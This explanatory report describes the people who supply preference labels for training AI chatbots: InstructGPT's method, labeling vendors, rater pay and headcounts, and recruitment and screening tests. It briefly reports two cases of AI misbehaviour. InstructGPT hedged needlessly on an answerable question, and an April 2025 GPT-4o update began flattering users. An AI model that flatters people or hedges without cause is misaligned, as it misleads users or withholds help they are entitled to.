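# The paid raters who supply preference labels for frontier AI models

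## Preference labels and the people who can supply them

AI chatbot developers hire paid raters, often through other firms, to judge the chatbots' answers. A rater reads a question and two or more answers, then records which answer is better. This record is called a preference label. It can be a choice between two answers, a ranking of several or a score for each, as long as it implies that one answer is better than another. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies have trained their models partly on such labels. Raters are also called annotators, labelers, crowdworkers, AI trainers or tutors.

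Preference labels are used after a first, much larger stage of training, in which a language model learns only to predict the next word in text, most of it from the internet. A model that has had only this training responds oddly to prompts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a Meta model prompted with the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gave George W. Bush's name and then went on about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. A model that had gone through the later stages of training named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

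Companies also pay people to write some good answers for the model to copy. But judging an answer is far easier than writing one, and Lambert counts this among the main reasons comparisons work so well as training data. The winning answer only has to be better than the others on the screen, and sometimes every answer shown is wrong.

### From the rater's screen to the trained model

Preference labels are usually used for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that score well by a measure learned from those labels. The standard example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built in 2022, some months before ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the work in unusual detail. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labeling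 firm, selecting those who did well on a screening test. Most of the prompts (the questions and instructions for the model) came from OpenAI's customers, and the contractors wrote the rest.

The contractors first wrote good answers themselves. OpenAI trained its older model, GPT-3, to imitate those answers on about 13,000 prompts. This was paid work on a chatbot, but it produced no preference labels.

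To supply preference labels, a contractor saw a prompt and between four and nine answers to it, all generated by OpenAI's models. One example prompt from Ouyang and colleagues asks for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, makes friends with a seal and returns home. The contractor scored each answer from 1 to 7 and marked particular faults, such as ignoring the instruction or containing violent content, then ranked the answers from best to worst, with ties allowed.

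OpenAI broke each ranking into pairs. A ranking of K answers gives K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so a ranking of four yields 6 comparisons and a ranking of nine yields 36. Those 36 comparisons hold less information than 36 separate judgments would, because the eight between neighboring answers determine the other 28. When OpenAI's researchers shuffled all the pairs together as if they were separate pieces of evidence, the model trained on them overfitted, meaning it fitted the training examples too closely and did worse on new ones. They fixed the problem by feeding in all the pairs from one prompt together.

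That next model is the reward model, whose job is to predict which answer raters would prefer. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. The difference between two such numbers stands for the odds that a rater picks one answer over the other:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If the two scores are equal, the model predicts that a rater is equally likely to choose either answer. If A scores one point higher, it predicts that the rater will choose A about 73% of the time, and with a two-point lead, about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible under the model. Only the gaps between scores carry meaning, so the reward model's measure of a good answer comes entirely from raters' comparisons.

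The last step did not involve the raters. OpenAI gave its model about 31,000 customer prompts without human labels. The reward model scored the model's answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the model from drifting too far from the version trained on the contractors' own writing. The team could then collect new comparisons on the improved model and repeat the process, though in practice most comparisons came from the earlier version.

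*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) points out that when several raters judge the same answers, someone has to combine their verdicts, for instance by majority vote, before the reward model is trained on them. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, use the same human input but skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the pairs.

InstructGPT sometimes hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this hedging came partly from OpenAI's instruction to its contractors to reward answers that admit uncertainty. They thought the contractors had favored hedged answers, a preference that the reward model then learned and passed on to InstructGPT.

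### How few people it takes

The reward model's training set covered about 33,000 prompts, with 6 to 36 pairs of answers each. That makes roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons, minus the ties, which OpenAI discarded. If the 40 or so contractors shared the ranking evenly, each ranked answers to roughly 800 prompts. The total is little labor for a company, yet raters preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT to those of a GPT-3 more than 100 times larger. They also preferred the full-sized InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time.

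Most comparisons were labeled by only one contractor each to keep costs down, so there was no majority vote. Contractors who judged the same answers agreed about 73% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance, so a different contractor would have given a different label on a fair share of prompts.

The preferences InstructGPT learned from its 40 contractors were mostly ones that other contractors shared. OpenAI hired a second group from the same vendors, whose labels were not used in training, and this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. The researchers also split the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of people in their training groups 72.4% of the time and the choices of the group left out 69.6% of the time. Neither test included people who would never sign up for such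 work, so the results don't show whether those people share the same preferences.

The labels also reflected more than the contractors' own taste. OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and told the contractors to put helpfulness first when labeling training data. What the contractors judged depended on prompts from customers, who came off a waitlist that had started with OpenAI employees. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged all this and claimed only to have aligned the model to a particular group of people, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'".

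How much the choice of raters matters depends on what a company wants from them, and Coyne distinguishes three purposes that developers tend to confuse. A company may want raters to extend its designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, in which case it should hire whoever best reproduces that judgment and may overrule them at will. It may want evidence, which calls for experts if the question is factual, or for a cross-section of a community or people who know it well if the question is what that community finds acceptable. Or it may give raters some authority over what the model does, which Coyne thinks is plausible only for a random or representative group, and only if the company consents. OpenAI's screening favored contractors who agreed with its researchers, which fits the first purpose best.

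A more basic doubt is whether a label records a preference at all. People will answer a question on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever cues are available. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that this happens often in the value judgments that matter most for training. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from two RLHF datasets, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This is a position paper, and one would expect the effect to be large for questions of harm, so the figure can't be assumed to hold for tasks such as checking a sum. Still, the result shows that the choice of which raters to keep can change the majority label.

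Nobody outside the companies can repeat the per-person calculation for later models. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reports that Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, its 2023 model, but Meta did not give the number of raters.

### Other sources of preference signals

Professional raters are one source of preference labels among several. Users supply signals when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down or choose between two answers side by side. OpenAI added the thumbs data as an extra training signal for a GPT-4o update in April 2025, then withdrew the update within days because the model had started to flatter people. The new signal had probably contributed to the flattery, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). AI models can also do the judging. Anthropic, for example, has a model pick the better of two answers using written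 principles. A developer's own staff can label too, as members of the Polish consortium described in *PLLuM* (2025) did alongside outside annotators. In mathematics or precise instruction-following, a program can sometimes pair a right answer with a wrong one without anyone having to judge them.

Cost pushes companies toward AI labels. Lambert estimates that a single preference label costs a dollar or more from a human, sometimes over ten, and less than a cent from an AI model. The mix of human and AI labels used to train the latest models is unknown, but Lambert reports that the leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. This helps explain why they keep paying for it and publish so little about it.

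### How far to trust the evidence

AI companies' own papers and official filings are the strongest evidence on who the raters are, because the company chose the people, or at least signed the contract, and has something to lose by misstating the facts in public. The weakness of these sources is that they often leave information out. Chalkidis reviewed the public documents for six families of models from five companies and found that most of the detail on raters came from the early papers of 2022 and 2023. OpenAI gave the ages, sexes and nationalities of InstructGPT's contractors, but Chalkidis found nothing further for GPT-4 and its successors. Some companies regularly include a passage on raters. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model and how it was tested, has a section headed "Crowd workers". Among official filings, lawsuits need extra care because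 a complaint establishes only what the plaintiffs allege.

Surveys of workers rank next. Workers know their own pay, hours and schooling, and a survey can reach people whom no company has described. But respondents choose to take part, so they may not be representative, and workers hired through several layers of contractors may not know which company's model they are labeling for.

Press investigations and leaked documents can reveal information a company would rather keep private, such as pay rates or instructions. They are usually reliable about the specific case they cover, but they are hard to generalize from because reporters look for striking cases and a leaked file may describe only one project in one month.

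Claims by vendors, the firms that recruit and manage raters for AI companies, deserve the least trust. Vendors are selling their workforce, so they benefit from making it sound large and highly qualified. Lambert, who has bought preference data, reports that some data companies have named customers they had never worked with.

Much of the reporting on "data workers" is about jobs other than preference rating, such as drawing boxes around objects in photographs or screening violent posts for a social network. Those workers may share an employer or a city with preference raters, but their pay and background are not evidence about who ranks chatbot answers. Academic work on preference data also draws on this coverage. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites a January 2023 TIME story about Kenyan workers who earned less than $2 an hour to make ChatGPT "less toxic". That could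 mean tagging toxic passages so that a filter can catch them or ranking answers, and the wage is evidence about preference raters only if the workers ranked answers.

The same confusion can arise inside a single chatbot project. Meta said it tested the people who wrote sample answers for Llama 2 on grammar, reading comprehension and sensitive topics. As Chalkidis notes, it is unknown whether the people who supplied the 1.4 million comparisons took the same tests.

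## The vendors between AI companies and raters

OpenAI found InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors through two other firms, and AI companies still usually buy labels through a vendor. The vendor finds, pays and supervises the raters, so the company that trains the model often doesn't know who they are.

### How an order for labels travels

The AI company starts an order by specifying what the prompts should be about, what makes one answer better than another, and how many comparisons it wants. The vendor's managers turn this into a project that a stranger can work on from home. They write instructions with worked examples, build the screen that shows the prompt and the answers, and set a time limit and a rate of pay.

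Then the vendor invites people from its own list or gets them from a subcontractor. GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary that supplies raters to Google, employs some of its raters directly and takes others from staffing firms, according to Wired reporting cited in Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*.

The raters do the tasks. Reviewers, who are often experienced raters, check some or all of the work and send back what falls short. The vendor then delivers the approved labels. Lambert describes delivery in batches, which lets the AI company look at early labels and correct its instructions before the rest arrive.

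Vendors also pass on changes that AI companies make partway through a project. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* follows a freelance communications expert, under the name Victoria, whom a broker hired to work for a leading AI lab. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and she earned nothing for tasks that ran over. The number of people on the project also tripled, which Victoria guessed was meant to keep tasks from waiting. Label quality probably changed too, since raters with less time check fewer facts.

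The vendor knows more than either the AI company or the raters. It has the raters' names, résumés and payment details, and it knows who the client is. The AI company may see only an ID number beside each label unless it asks for more, as OpenAI did when it collected the ages and nationalities of InstructGPT's contractors.

Raters know the least about whose models they are rating, and many hear only of "the client". Mercor, a San Francisco firm that hires professionals for AI training, does not tell its recruits whose AI they are training, according to Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*. Some raters may not even know which vendor they work for. Surge AI, one of the largest vendors, recruits through a subsidiary called DataAnnotation, whose website does not mention Surge. Asked about the connection in 2023, Surge declined to answer, citing its clients' confidentiality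 demands, according to a profile by Contrary Research, which studies private companies for investors. Google's raters at GlobalLogic, however, know that they are judging Google's products.

### Kinds of vendor

Some vendors run the whole project and hand over finished data. Surge, founded in 2020, is the clearest example. According to Contrary Research, Surge's annotators compare answers to the same question, record which is better and explain why, which is preference labeling in the strict sense. Its clients have included OpenAI since 2021, Anthropic since 2022, Google, Meta, Microsoft and France's Mistral. Meta paid it $150 million in 2024, and Google's contract grew to more than $100 million a year. Surge had about 250 staff of its own in 2024, because almost all its labelers are contractors.

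Scale AI, founded in 2016, built the platforms Remotasks, for labeling images, and Outlier, for language models. Before 2025 it served OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft. GlobalLogic is an engineering firm that does rating as a sideline. In February 2025 it managed about 1,800 people who rated, labeled and trained Google's AI products, according to a union complaint reported in *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* (Eidelson, 2025).

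A second group of firms started out in recruitment. Mercor began in 2023 as a hiring platform, and Handshake connected university students with employers. Turing found software engineers for companies until OpenAI hired it in 2022 to help train Codex, a model that writes code. A smaller firm, micro1, vets experts and sends them to AI labs. These firms' main asset is a list of people with credentials. Contrary Research puts Surge in the same group. The boundary is blurry because Surge also recruits doctors and lawyers, and Mercor now builds its own training materials.

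Prolific, a British company, runs a panel of people who take part in paid research. Clients can select participants by age, sex or country, which helps when they want raters who resemble a given population. Academic teams have collected preference labels through Prolific, but that doesn't show that the makers of the best-known chatbots do.

Appen, an Australian company, is one of the older crowd firms, which supplied large numbers of people for small tasks. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'*, drawing on Bloomberg's interviews, reports that in 2023 workers at Appen and the consultancy Accenture reviewed answers from Bard, the chatbot that became Gemini. In January 2024 Appen told its shareholders that Google was ending its contracts, which had brought in $82.8 million the year before. Sama, another older firm, employed the Kenyan workers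 in the TIME story about ChatGPT. They tagged toxic passages for a filter rather than ranking answers.

AI companies can also use their own staff instead of vendors. xAI, the developer of Grok, directly hires people it calls AI tutors. Business Insider reported in September 2025 that xAI had about 1,500 people on its annotation team before it laid off roughly a third of them. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) reported that Meta drafted its own engineers to label data, which helped set off a revolt in the 6,500-person unit.

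### Why the headcounts don't compare

The large numbers that vendors advertise cover very different things. Mercor's website advertises more than 5 million domain experts, but it also mentions "tens of thousands" of professionals earning money there. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, gave Fast Company a figure of more than 100,000, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish article on what doctors and lawyers earn from this work.

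| Firm | Published count | What the number covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handshake | 18 million | Students and alumni its recruiting network reaches | Contrary Research |
| Mercor | More than 5 million | "Domain experts", not otherwise defined | Mercor |
| Turing | More than 3 million | Developers in its worldwide pool | Contrary Research |
| Surge AI | More than 1 million | Contractors, specialized or not, in 50 countries | Contrary Research |
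| Surge AI | Hundreds of thousands | Gig workers | Dagens PS |
| Appen | More than 1 million | People registered in its crowd | Appen's own marketing |
| Prolific | More than 200,000 | Participants it calls active | Prolific's own marketing |
| GlobalLogic | About 1,800 | Employees on Google's AI products, early 2025 | Eidelson |
| xAI | About 1,500 | Annotation staff before the 2025 layoffs | Business Insider |

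A vendor's count of millions may include people who registered but never took a test, passed the test but never got a project, or worked for one week and then waited for months. The same engineer may also have accounts with several vendors, so the counts can't simply be added together. The gap between the number of applicants and the number of people given work can be wide. In a separate profile of Mercor, Contrary Research reported that the company had evaluated 468,000 applicants by February 2025, and credited it with deploying "hundreds of domain experts".

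Pay gives a better idea of how much work is being done. Mercor advertises that it pays its experts $4 million a day, at an average of more than $95 an hour. That buys at most about 42,000 hours of work a day, or 295,000 a week if the figure holds on weekends, which is enough for roughly 7,400 full-time jobs. Since most people on such platforms presumably work part-time, it is plausible that "tens of thousands" are earning, but 5 million can only be the number of names on a list.

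The daily figure itself looks believable. Mercor's revenue was running at $2 billion a year in June 2026, and about two-thirds of it goes to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. That share comes to about $3.7 million a day.

The GlobalLogic and xAI figures are small because they count people who had a job at a particular moment. They are more useful for working out who the raters are, but neither is a count of people who supplied preference labels, since both teams also did other work.

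### Google's raters at GlobalLogic

GlobalLogic had long managed generalist raters, who judged Google's search results. In 2023 it added "super raters" to work on Google's AI products. Most of what the public knows about them comes from current and former raters who spoke to Wired, The Nation and the Guardian. According to Tangermann's summary in *AI Grunt Work*, the Guardian's September 2025 investigation described thousands of contractors training Gemini and correcting its mistakes, some of whom were exposed to very disturbing content.

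Nobody outside Google knows how many raters work for it through contractors. The Nation (2025) quoted an estimate of up to 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors. It came from a woman who had been helping GlobalLogic's raters at their request, so it is an informed outsider's guess. If it is roughly right, GlobalLogic's 1,800 were a minority, and what reporters have learned about them may not hold for the rest. The number at GlobalLogic has also fallen. Wired found in 2025 that more than 200 people on the project had lost their jobs within about two months.

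In December 2024 TechCrunch reported that Google had changed its instructions for raters it doesn't employ, and that GlobalLogic had passed the change on to them. The raters had been free to skip prompts that called for expertise they lacked, but now had to rate the parts they understood and add a note. Some of them worried in internal chats about the effect on Gemini's accuracy. Google replied, in a statement Android Authority reprinted, that raters also give feedback on style and format, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but are helpful in aggregate. Nine months later Google gave the Guardian nearly the same answer but added the word "models".

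One reading of this denial is that Google uses the ratings only as a measurement. It might have raters compare two versions of Gemini and release the one they prefer, without using any ratings in training. Google has long described its search raters in similar words, saying that their ratings don't directly affect how a page ranks, so the statement may describe the same arrangement for AI.

But "directly" leaves room for indirect influence. In RLHF, ratings affect the chatbot only through the reward model, so OpenAI could have said the same of InstructGPT's contractors, although their labels shaped the model thoroughly. The workers speak of training Gemini, and The Nation reports that GlobalLogic assigned them to support Google engineers on it. But raters see only what is on their screens and can't know where their ratings go. It is well documented that these workers judged Gemini's answers.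 Their judgments were probably used to train Gemini, but that is still an inference.

The arrangement also lets Google say that it doesn't employ the raters. When the Alphabet Workers Union alleged in February 2025 that GlobalLogic had banned talk of wages on its internal forums and fired a super rater who raised the subject, a Google spokesperson replied, "These individuals are employees of Hitachi, not Alphabet." US labor officials had rejected that argument for two other groups of Google contract staff, who worked on its help pages and on YouTube Music, ruling that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had enough control over them to count as their employer. Alphabet was contesting the rulings in court, and they didn't cover the raters.

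### The engineers who compare code for Claude Code

Contractors for Snorkel, a company that makes training data and tests for AI models, judged the work of Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code. Business Insider obtained instructions and accounts from contractors on the project, which Snorkel called Marlin. dev.ua's *The "Invisible Army" of Developers*, a detailed retelling of the story, puts the number of engineers at nearly 1,000.

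A contractor first picked a code repository, the folder that holds a program's source code, from a list of thousands on the code-sharing site GitHub. The contractor then set up a proposed change to that code and wrote a prompt explaining what the model should do. Two models each wrote a version, and the contractor chose the better one. The contractor also had to write follow-up prompts to check whether the models kept track of the conversation. The work then needed approval at Snorkel, and some of it needed more than one approval.

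One contractor asked for a reorganization of the code that stored information about a system's runs, to make it clearer without changing what it did. Another asked for a fix to a security weakness in how MLflow, a widely used open-source machine learning tool, loaded additional software. The contractor had to judge whether the fix stopped attackers from inserting commands while still letting legitimate users install what they needed. Few people could judge that without years of programming experience.

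Each choice between two versions is a preference label, but it is less clear how Anthropic used the labels. Snorkel's instructions described a test of one model against another, which might serve only to pick the better one. According to dev.ua, the goal was to teach Claude Code to write simpler, more maintainable code. The same choices could serve both purposes. The contractors can't tell which, because they don't know which versions they are comparing.

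Two contractors said they earned $280 for a Marlin task that took about an hour. Lambert's estimate for a typical human preference label goes up to about $10. The Marlin task presumably pays more because it also includes finding the repository, writing the prompt and reading two sets of code closely.

Marlin also had about 25 times as many people as InstructGPT's whole rater pool, and they covered a single skill. All of them had experience in software development, so they judged code as working programmers and may have preferred different code than a beginner using Claude Code would.

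### How Meta's stake in Scale moved the work

In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% nonvoting stake in Scale AI and hired Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run its new "superintelligence" unit. Scale's other large clients were Meta's competitors, and they had reason to worry because a labeling order can reveal what a model does badly and what its developer plans to fix next, sometimes months before release.

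Google, Scale's largest customer, moved first. It had planned to pay Scale about $200 million that year but now planned to leave, according to five people who spoke to Reuters for *Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025). The $200 million equaled nearly a quarter of Scale's 2024 revenue of $870 million. OpenAI's finance chief at first signaled that OpenAI would keep working with Scale, but within days Fortune (2025) carried a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was phasing out the work. Contrary Research reports that Microsoft and xAI also ended their contracts.

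Labelbox, a rival data-labeling company, expected "hundreds of millions of new revenue" from Scale's departing customers, and Handshake, another rival, said demand from the top AI labs had tripled overnight, according to the newsletter ARPU. Both had an obvious interest in appearing to be the labs' new favorite. Contrary Research says Mercor and Surge gained the most, and Mercor's later revenue supports this.

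The raters may have changed along with the vendor. A company that leaves Scale for Mercor can keep the same specification, but the people who apply it come from a different list, were screened differently, and often have a different profession. Some raters may have followed the work by signing up elsewhere. No AI company has published a comparison of its rater pool before and after the switch, so the size of the change is unknown. A description of one company's raters in early 2025 could have been out of date by that autumn.

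Less than a year later, Meta paused all its work with Mercor after Mercor was hacked. Mercor disclosed in March 2026 that the hackers had got in through a flaw connected to LiteLLM, an open-source tool. A sample of the allegedly stolen data referred to workplace messages and included videos that appeared to show workers talking with Mercor's AI systems. Here too, the client probably feared that competitors would learn its training methods. Contrary Research says clients left Mercor only briefly, but 茄子 reports that Meta had still not returned in late July.

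### Who supplies whom in late 2026

Mercor has the best-documented client list. It told potential investors in 2026 that its top customers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the newer labs Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab, according to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% of its $614 million revenue in the first half of the year came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Mercor had reason to impress investors, but inventing customers would have been a legal risk. By November, investors had valued the company at $20 billion, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026). Later that month, Mercor was planning an Asian office to win clients there, including Chinese model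 developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

Surge supplies training data to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, according to a September 2026 Dagens PS article based on Fast Company's reporting. Snorkel is also a vendor for Anthropic. Most of the evidence on GlobalLogic's arrangement with Google is from 2025 and may be out of date.

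It is hard to establish which labs Scale still serves. In July 2026 Scale AI (2026) said that its data underpinned model development at "many of the major frontier labs", without naming any. The same announcement quoted Wang as chairman of Scale's board, so the tie to Meta that had worried the other clients remained. In early December, Scale laid off dozens of people from the team that serves AI labs. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) listed OpenAI and Google among the labs this team serves, which conflicts with the 2025 reports that both had left or were leaving. They may have come back for particular projects, or the article may have repeated an old client list. Until OpenAI or Google confirms that it uses Scale, it would be unwise to count Scale's workers among its current raters.

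The largest AI companies buy from several vendors at once, so no single vendor's workforce represents the raters behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. A contract also doesn't prove that a vendor supplies preference labels. Dagens PS reports that Mercor's experts write medical cases, legal questions and mathematical problems hard enough to make a model fail, then correct its answer. Surge's most heavily marketed product in August 2026 was the simulated workplace, in which an AI agent practices tasks and earns a reward for finishing them. Many of the people who build and check these environments may never be asked which of two answers they prefer.

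## How raters are recruited, tested and removed

Most people on a vendor's list never label anything for pay. Those who get paid work have answered an advertisement, sent a résumé, talked to an AI interviewer, passed some tests and then kept a good enough record to stay. Each step changes who remains in the pool.

### From the advertisement to the interview

Vendors advertise on their own websites and on LinkedIn. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) describes recruitment drives of more than 42,000 job posts. The journalists Arends and Cleary collected thousands of postings from one vendor, Mindrift, and found that they came with no promise of work. They argue that vendors sign people up partly to impress the AI companies whose contracts they want. If so, an advertisement for AI trainers doesn't show that the vendor has training work to offer.

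Recruitment advertisements target educated people who need extra income. Scale AI's platform Outlier invites doctoral students, journalists, teachers and librarians to be the experts that AI learns from, according to Qubit's *Emberek százezrei kapnak fizetést azért, hogy a te családi Facebook-fotóid alapján tanítsák* (2026), a Hungarian summary of the Guardian's interviews with ten workers.

凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article about these workers, describes how Mercor recruited a content marketer who goes by the name Katya. She first saw a LinkedIn post from a recruiter called Crossing Hurdles that advertised copywriting from $45 an hour. It led to a Mercor page with instructions to turn on her camera and talk to an AI named Melvin. She thought it looked like a scam and closed the tab. A few weeks later, still out of work, she got an invitation and did the interview. Some weeks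 after that, Mercor made her an offer on condition that she sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software.

Mercor compares the profile and résumé of applicants who come through LinkedIn with the role, and invites only strong matches to continue. The AI interview that follows usually takes about 20 minutes. According to Mercor's *AI Interview*, a help page for applicants, they can't ask for a human interviewer instead. Applicants need a computer with a camera, because phone browsers don't work, and interviews are in English unless the listing says otherwise. They can retake an interview up to three times, and the result counts toward every role that uses that interview.

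Bianet reports that AI interviewers also analyze candidates' speech. They count "ums" and words per minute, and use pace and enunciation to infer how logically a candidate thinks. It is unclear how much these measures affect who is selected, or whether people who speak smoothly label well. If the effect is large, it favors fluent English speakers over people who may judge answers just as carefully.

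An interview can show that a chemist knows chemistry, but not whether they will still read two long answers closely at the end of a four-hour session. For some roles, Mercor adds a written exercise in which applicants analyze AI answers against a rubric, according to Contrary Research. Mercor also checks the identity of everyone it selects and runs a background check before they start.

Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of its global talent pool, according to Bianet, which compares this to the Ivy League. The comparison overstates Mercor's selectivity if the pool includes people who only signed up. One to two percent of the 5 million experts it advertises would be 50,000 to 100,000 people, close to the number its chief executive has given for those earning money there. The acceptance rate may therefore reflect how much work Mercor has rather than how hard its tests are. Much of the selection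 also seems to happen before the interview. Contrary Research reports that by February 2025 Mercor had evaluated 468,000 applicants but held just over 100,000 interviews.

### What OpenAI tested for

The most detailed published account of a selection test for preference raters is still the one for InstructGPT. Earlier RLHF projects had mostly involved summarizing text, but OpenAI's customers could ask about anything, so the company wanted contractors who noticed sensitive material and handled it well. It scored candidates on four criteria.

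1. **Agreement on flagging sensitive speech.** OpenAI's researchers labeled a set of prompts and answers as sensitive or not, counting anything that could arouse strong negative feelings, whether toxic, sexual, violent, judgmental or political. They then measured how often each candidate agreed with them.
2. **Agreement on rankings.** Candidates ranked several model answers to customers' prompts by overall quality, and the researchers compared the rankings with their own.
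3. **Writing answers to sensitive prompts.** Candidates answered a small set of prompts that called for nuance. The researchers scored each answer from 1 to 7 and took the average.
4. **Self-assessed knowledge of different groups.** Candidates answered the question "For what topics or cultural groups are you comfortable identifying sensitive speech?"

OpenAI set soft cut-offs of 75% agreement on flagging and on rankings, and 6 out of 7 for the written answers. The fourth criterion was not scored, so the researchers used their judgment to make the final choice, working from anonymized data.

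OpenAI included the fourth criterion because it wanted a team that could collectively recognize sensitive speech in many areas. It said that for legal reasons it could not hire contractors by demographic group, so it could only ask candidates what they felt able to judge. It collected ages and nationalities through a voluntary survey of contractors it had already hired.

Published accounts of later models add little. Meta's paper on Llama 2 describes a similar test, used to select both the people who wrote answers and those who compared them. It covered language skills and sensitive topics, and candidates also ranked answers so that Meta could check how often their choices agreed with its own. Chalkidis found nothing comparable for GPT-4 or its successors. For newer models, most of the evidence on selection comes from vendors' help pages and from the workers themselves.

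### How an agreement test changes who remains

A test of agreement with the researchers screens out careless people, but it can also screen out careful people who disagree with them. The number of careful people it excludes depends on the questions.

Here is an invented example. An AI company tests applicants on choices between two answers and requires 75% agreement with its researchers. Some of the items are contested, meaning that careful people fall into two camps over which answer is better, as they might with a political joke. Let c be the share of contested items. Applicants who share the researchers' view agree with them on 90% of all items and slip on the rest. Applicants with the opposite view also agree on 90% of the uncontested items, but on only 10% of the contested ones. Their overall agreement is:

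0.9(1 − c) + 0.1c = 0.9 − 0.8c

These raters score 82% and pass if 10% of the items are contested, but score 58% and fail if 40% are. They fall below the cut-off once more than 18.75% of the items are contested.

Luck also matters in a short test. Suppose there are 20 questions, so that passing takes 15 matching answers.

| Applicant | Expected agreement | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, shares the researchers' view | 90% | 99% |
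| Careful, opposite view, 10% of items contested | 82% | 92% |
| Careful, opposite view, 40% of items contested | 58% | 1% |
| Picks at random without reading | 50% | 2% |

When 40% of the items are contested, the test screens out careful applicants who disagree with the researchers along with people who don't read the answers. If careful applicants are split evenly between the two views, about 99% of those who pass share the researchers' view. When 10% of the items are contested, about 52% do.

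Real opinions don't divide so neatly, but people disagree more on some items than on others. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 US crowdworkers sorted texts using the coding rules of published studies and disagreed more on the ambiguous texts. OpenAI's flagging test covered political and judgmental speech, where many items are probably contested.

There is some evidence that OpenAI's screening did little harm. The second group of contractors, who had not taken the screening test, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. But GPT-3 was so much worse at following instructions that people who disagreed on contested questions could still easily agree on which model was better.

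Losing dissenters is a problem only if the company wants to know what people in general prefer. If it wants raters who extend its designers' judgment, the first of Coyne's three purposes, the test is working as intended.

To catch carelessness without selecting for opinion, a company can keep c low by testing raters on items that nearly everyone answers the same way. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) did this for a task in which crowdworkers matched quotations about COVID vaccination to themes. Its test questions were four quotations that had very high agreement in an earlier round of labeling. In one, a speaker had encouraged sons and a daughter to vaccinate their children, which belongs under "Family & Friends" regardless of the rater's opinion of vaccines. Such items are harder to find when raters must choose the better of two decent answers.

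### Why vendors test at all

Lax screening is also expensive. Scale AI ran a program called Bulba Experts to train Google's AI, which was supposed to employ experts in their fields. Futurism, drawing on internal documents obtained by Inc., reports that between March 2023 and April 2024 contributors flooded the program with gibberish, false information and reasoning written by GPT. According to former contractors, many of them still got paid because Scale could hardly catch them all, and some who were caught returned using a VPN, a service that hides a user's location.

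Researchers who recruit people online have the same problem. *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (Celebi, Exley and colleagues, 2026) compared online participants, AI agents and people in a laboratory, and found high-quality data on some platforms but not others. It recommends recruiting broadly for a first study and then inviting back only the people who did well. For preference labels, this advice has the same weakness as the agreement test if doing well means giving the expected answer.

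Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) write in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* that raters commonly get a PDF of instructions and start labeling at once, with no chance to ask questions, and that someone checks quality after the data is in. The researchers recommend that raters pass a test on items with gold labels before starting, and that managers monitor agreement as the work goes on.

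### Trial work, monitoring and removal

Some projects, including some at Mercor, begin with a paid trial. Mercor also makes "instant offers" to people whose earlier interviews and assessments fit a new listing. These offers save experienced raters from repeating tests, but a mistake in one assessment can affect which later projects a person is offered.

Once work starts, managers can mix in ordinary-looking items whose correct answers, called gold labels, are already known. A rater who misses too many is probably careless or has misunderstood the instructions. Managers can also give the same item to several raters and compare their choices. Simple percentages overstate agreement, because two people choosing at random between two answers agree half the time. Statisticians therefore use measures such as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected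 by chance. InstructGPT's contractors agreed about 73% of the time, which would give an alpha of roughly 0.46 if each judgment is treated as a choice between two answers.

Checking raters against one another makes someone with a minority view look unreliable, even when the researchers have fixed no answers in advance. It also costs more because several raters must label the same item, so OpenAI paid for only one label on most of InstructGPT's comparisons.

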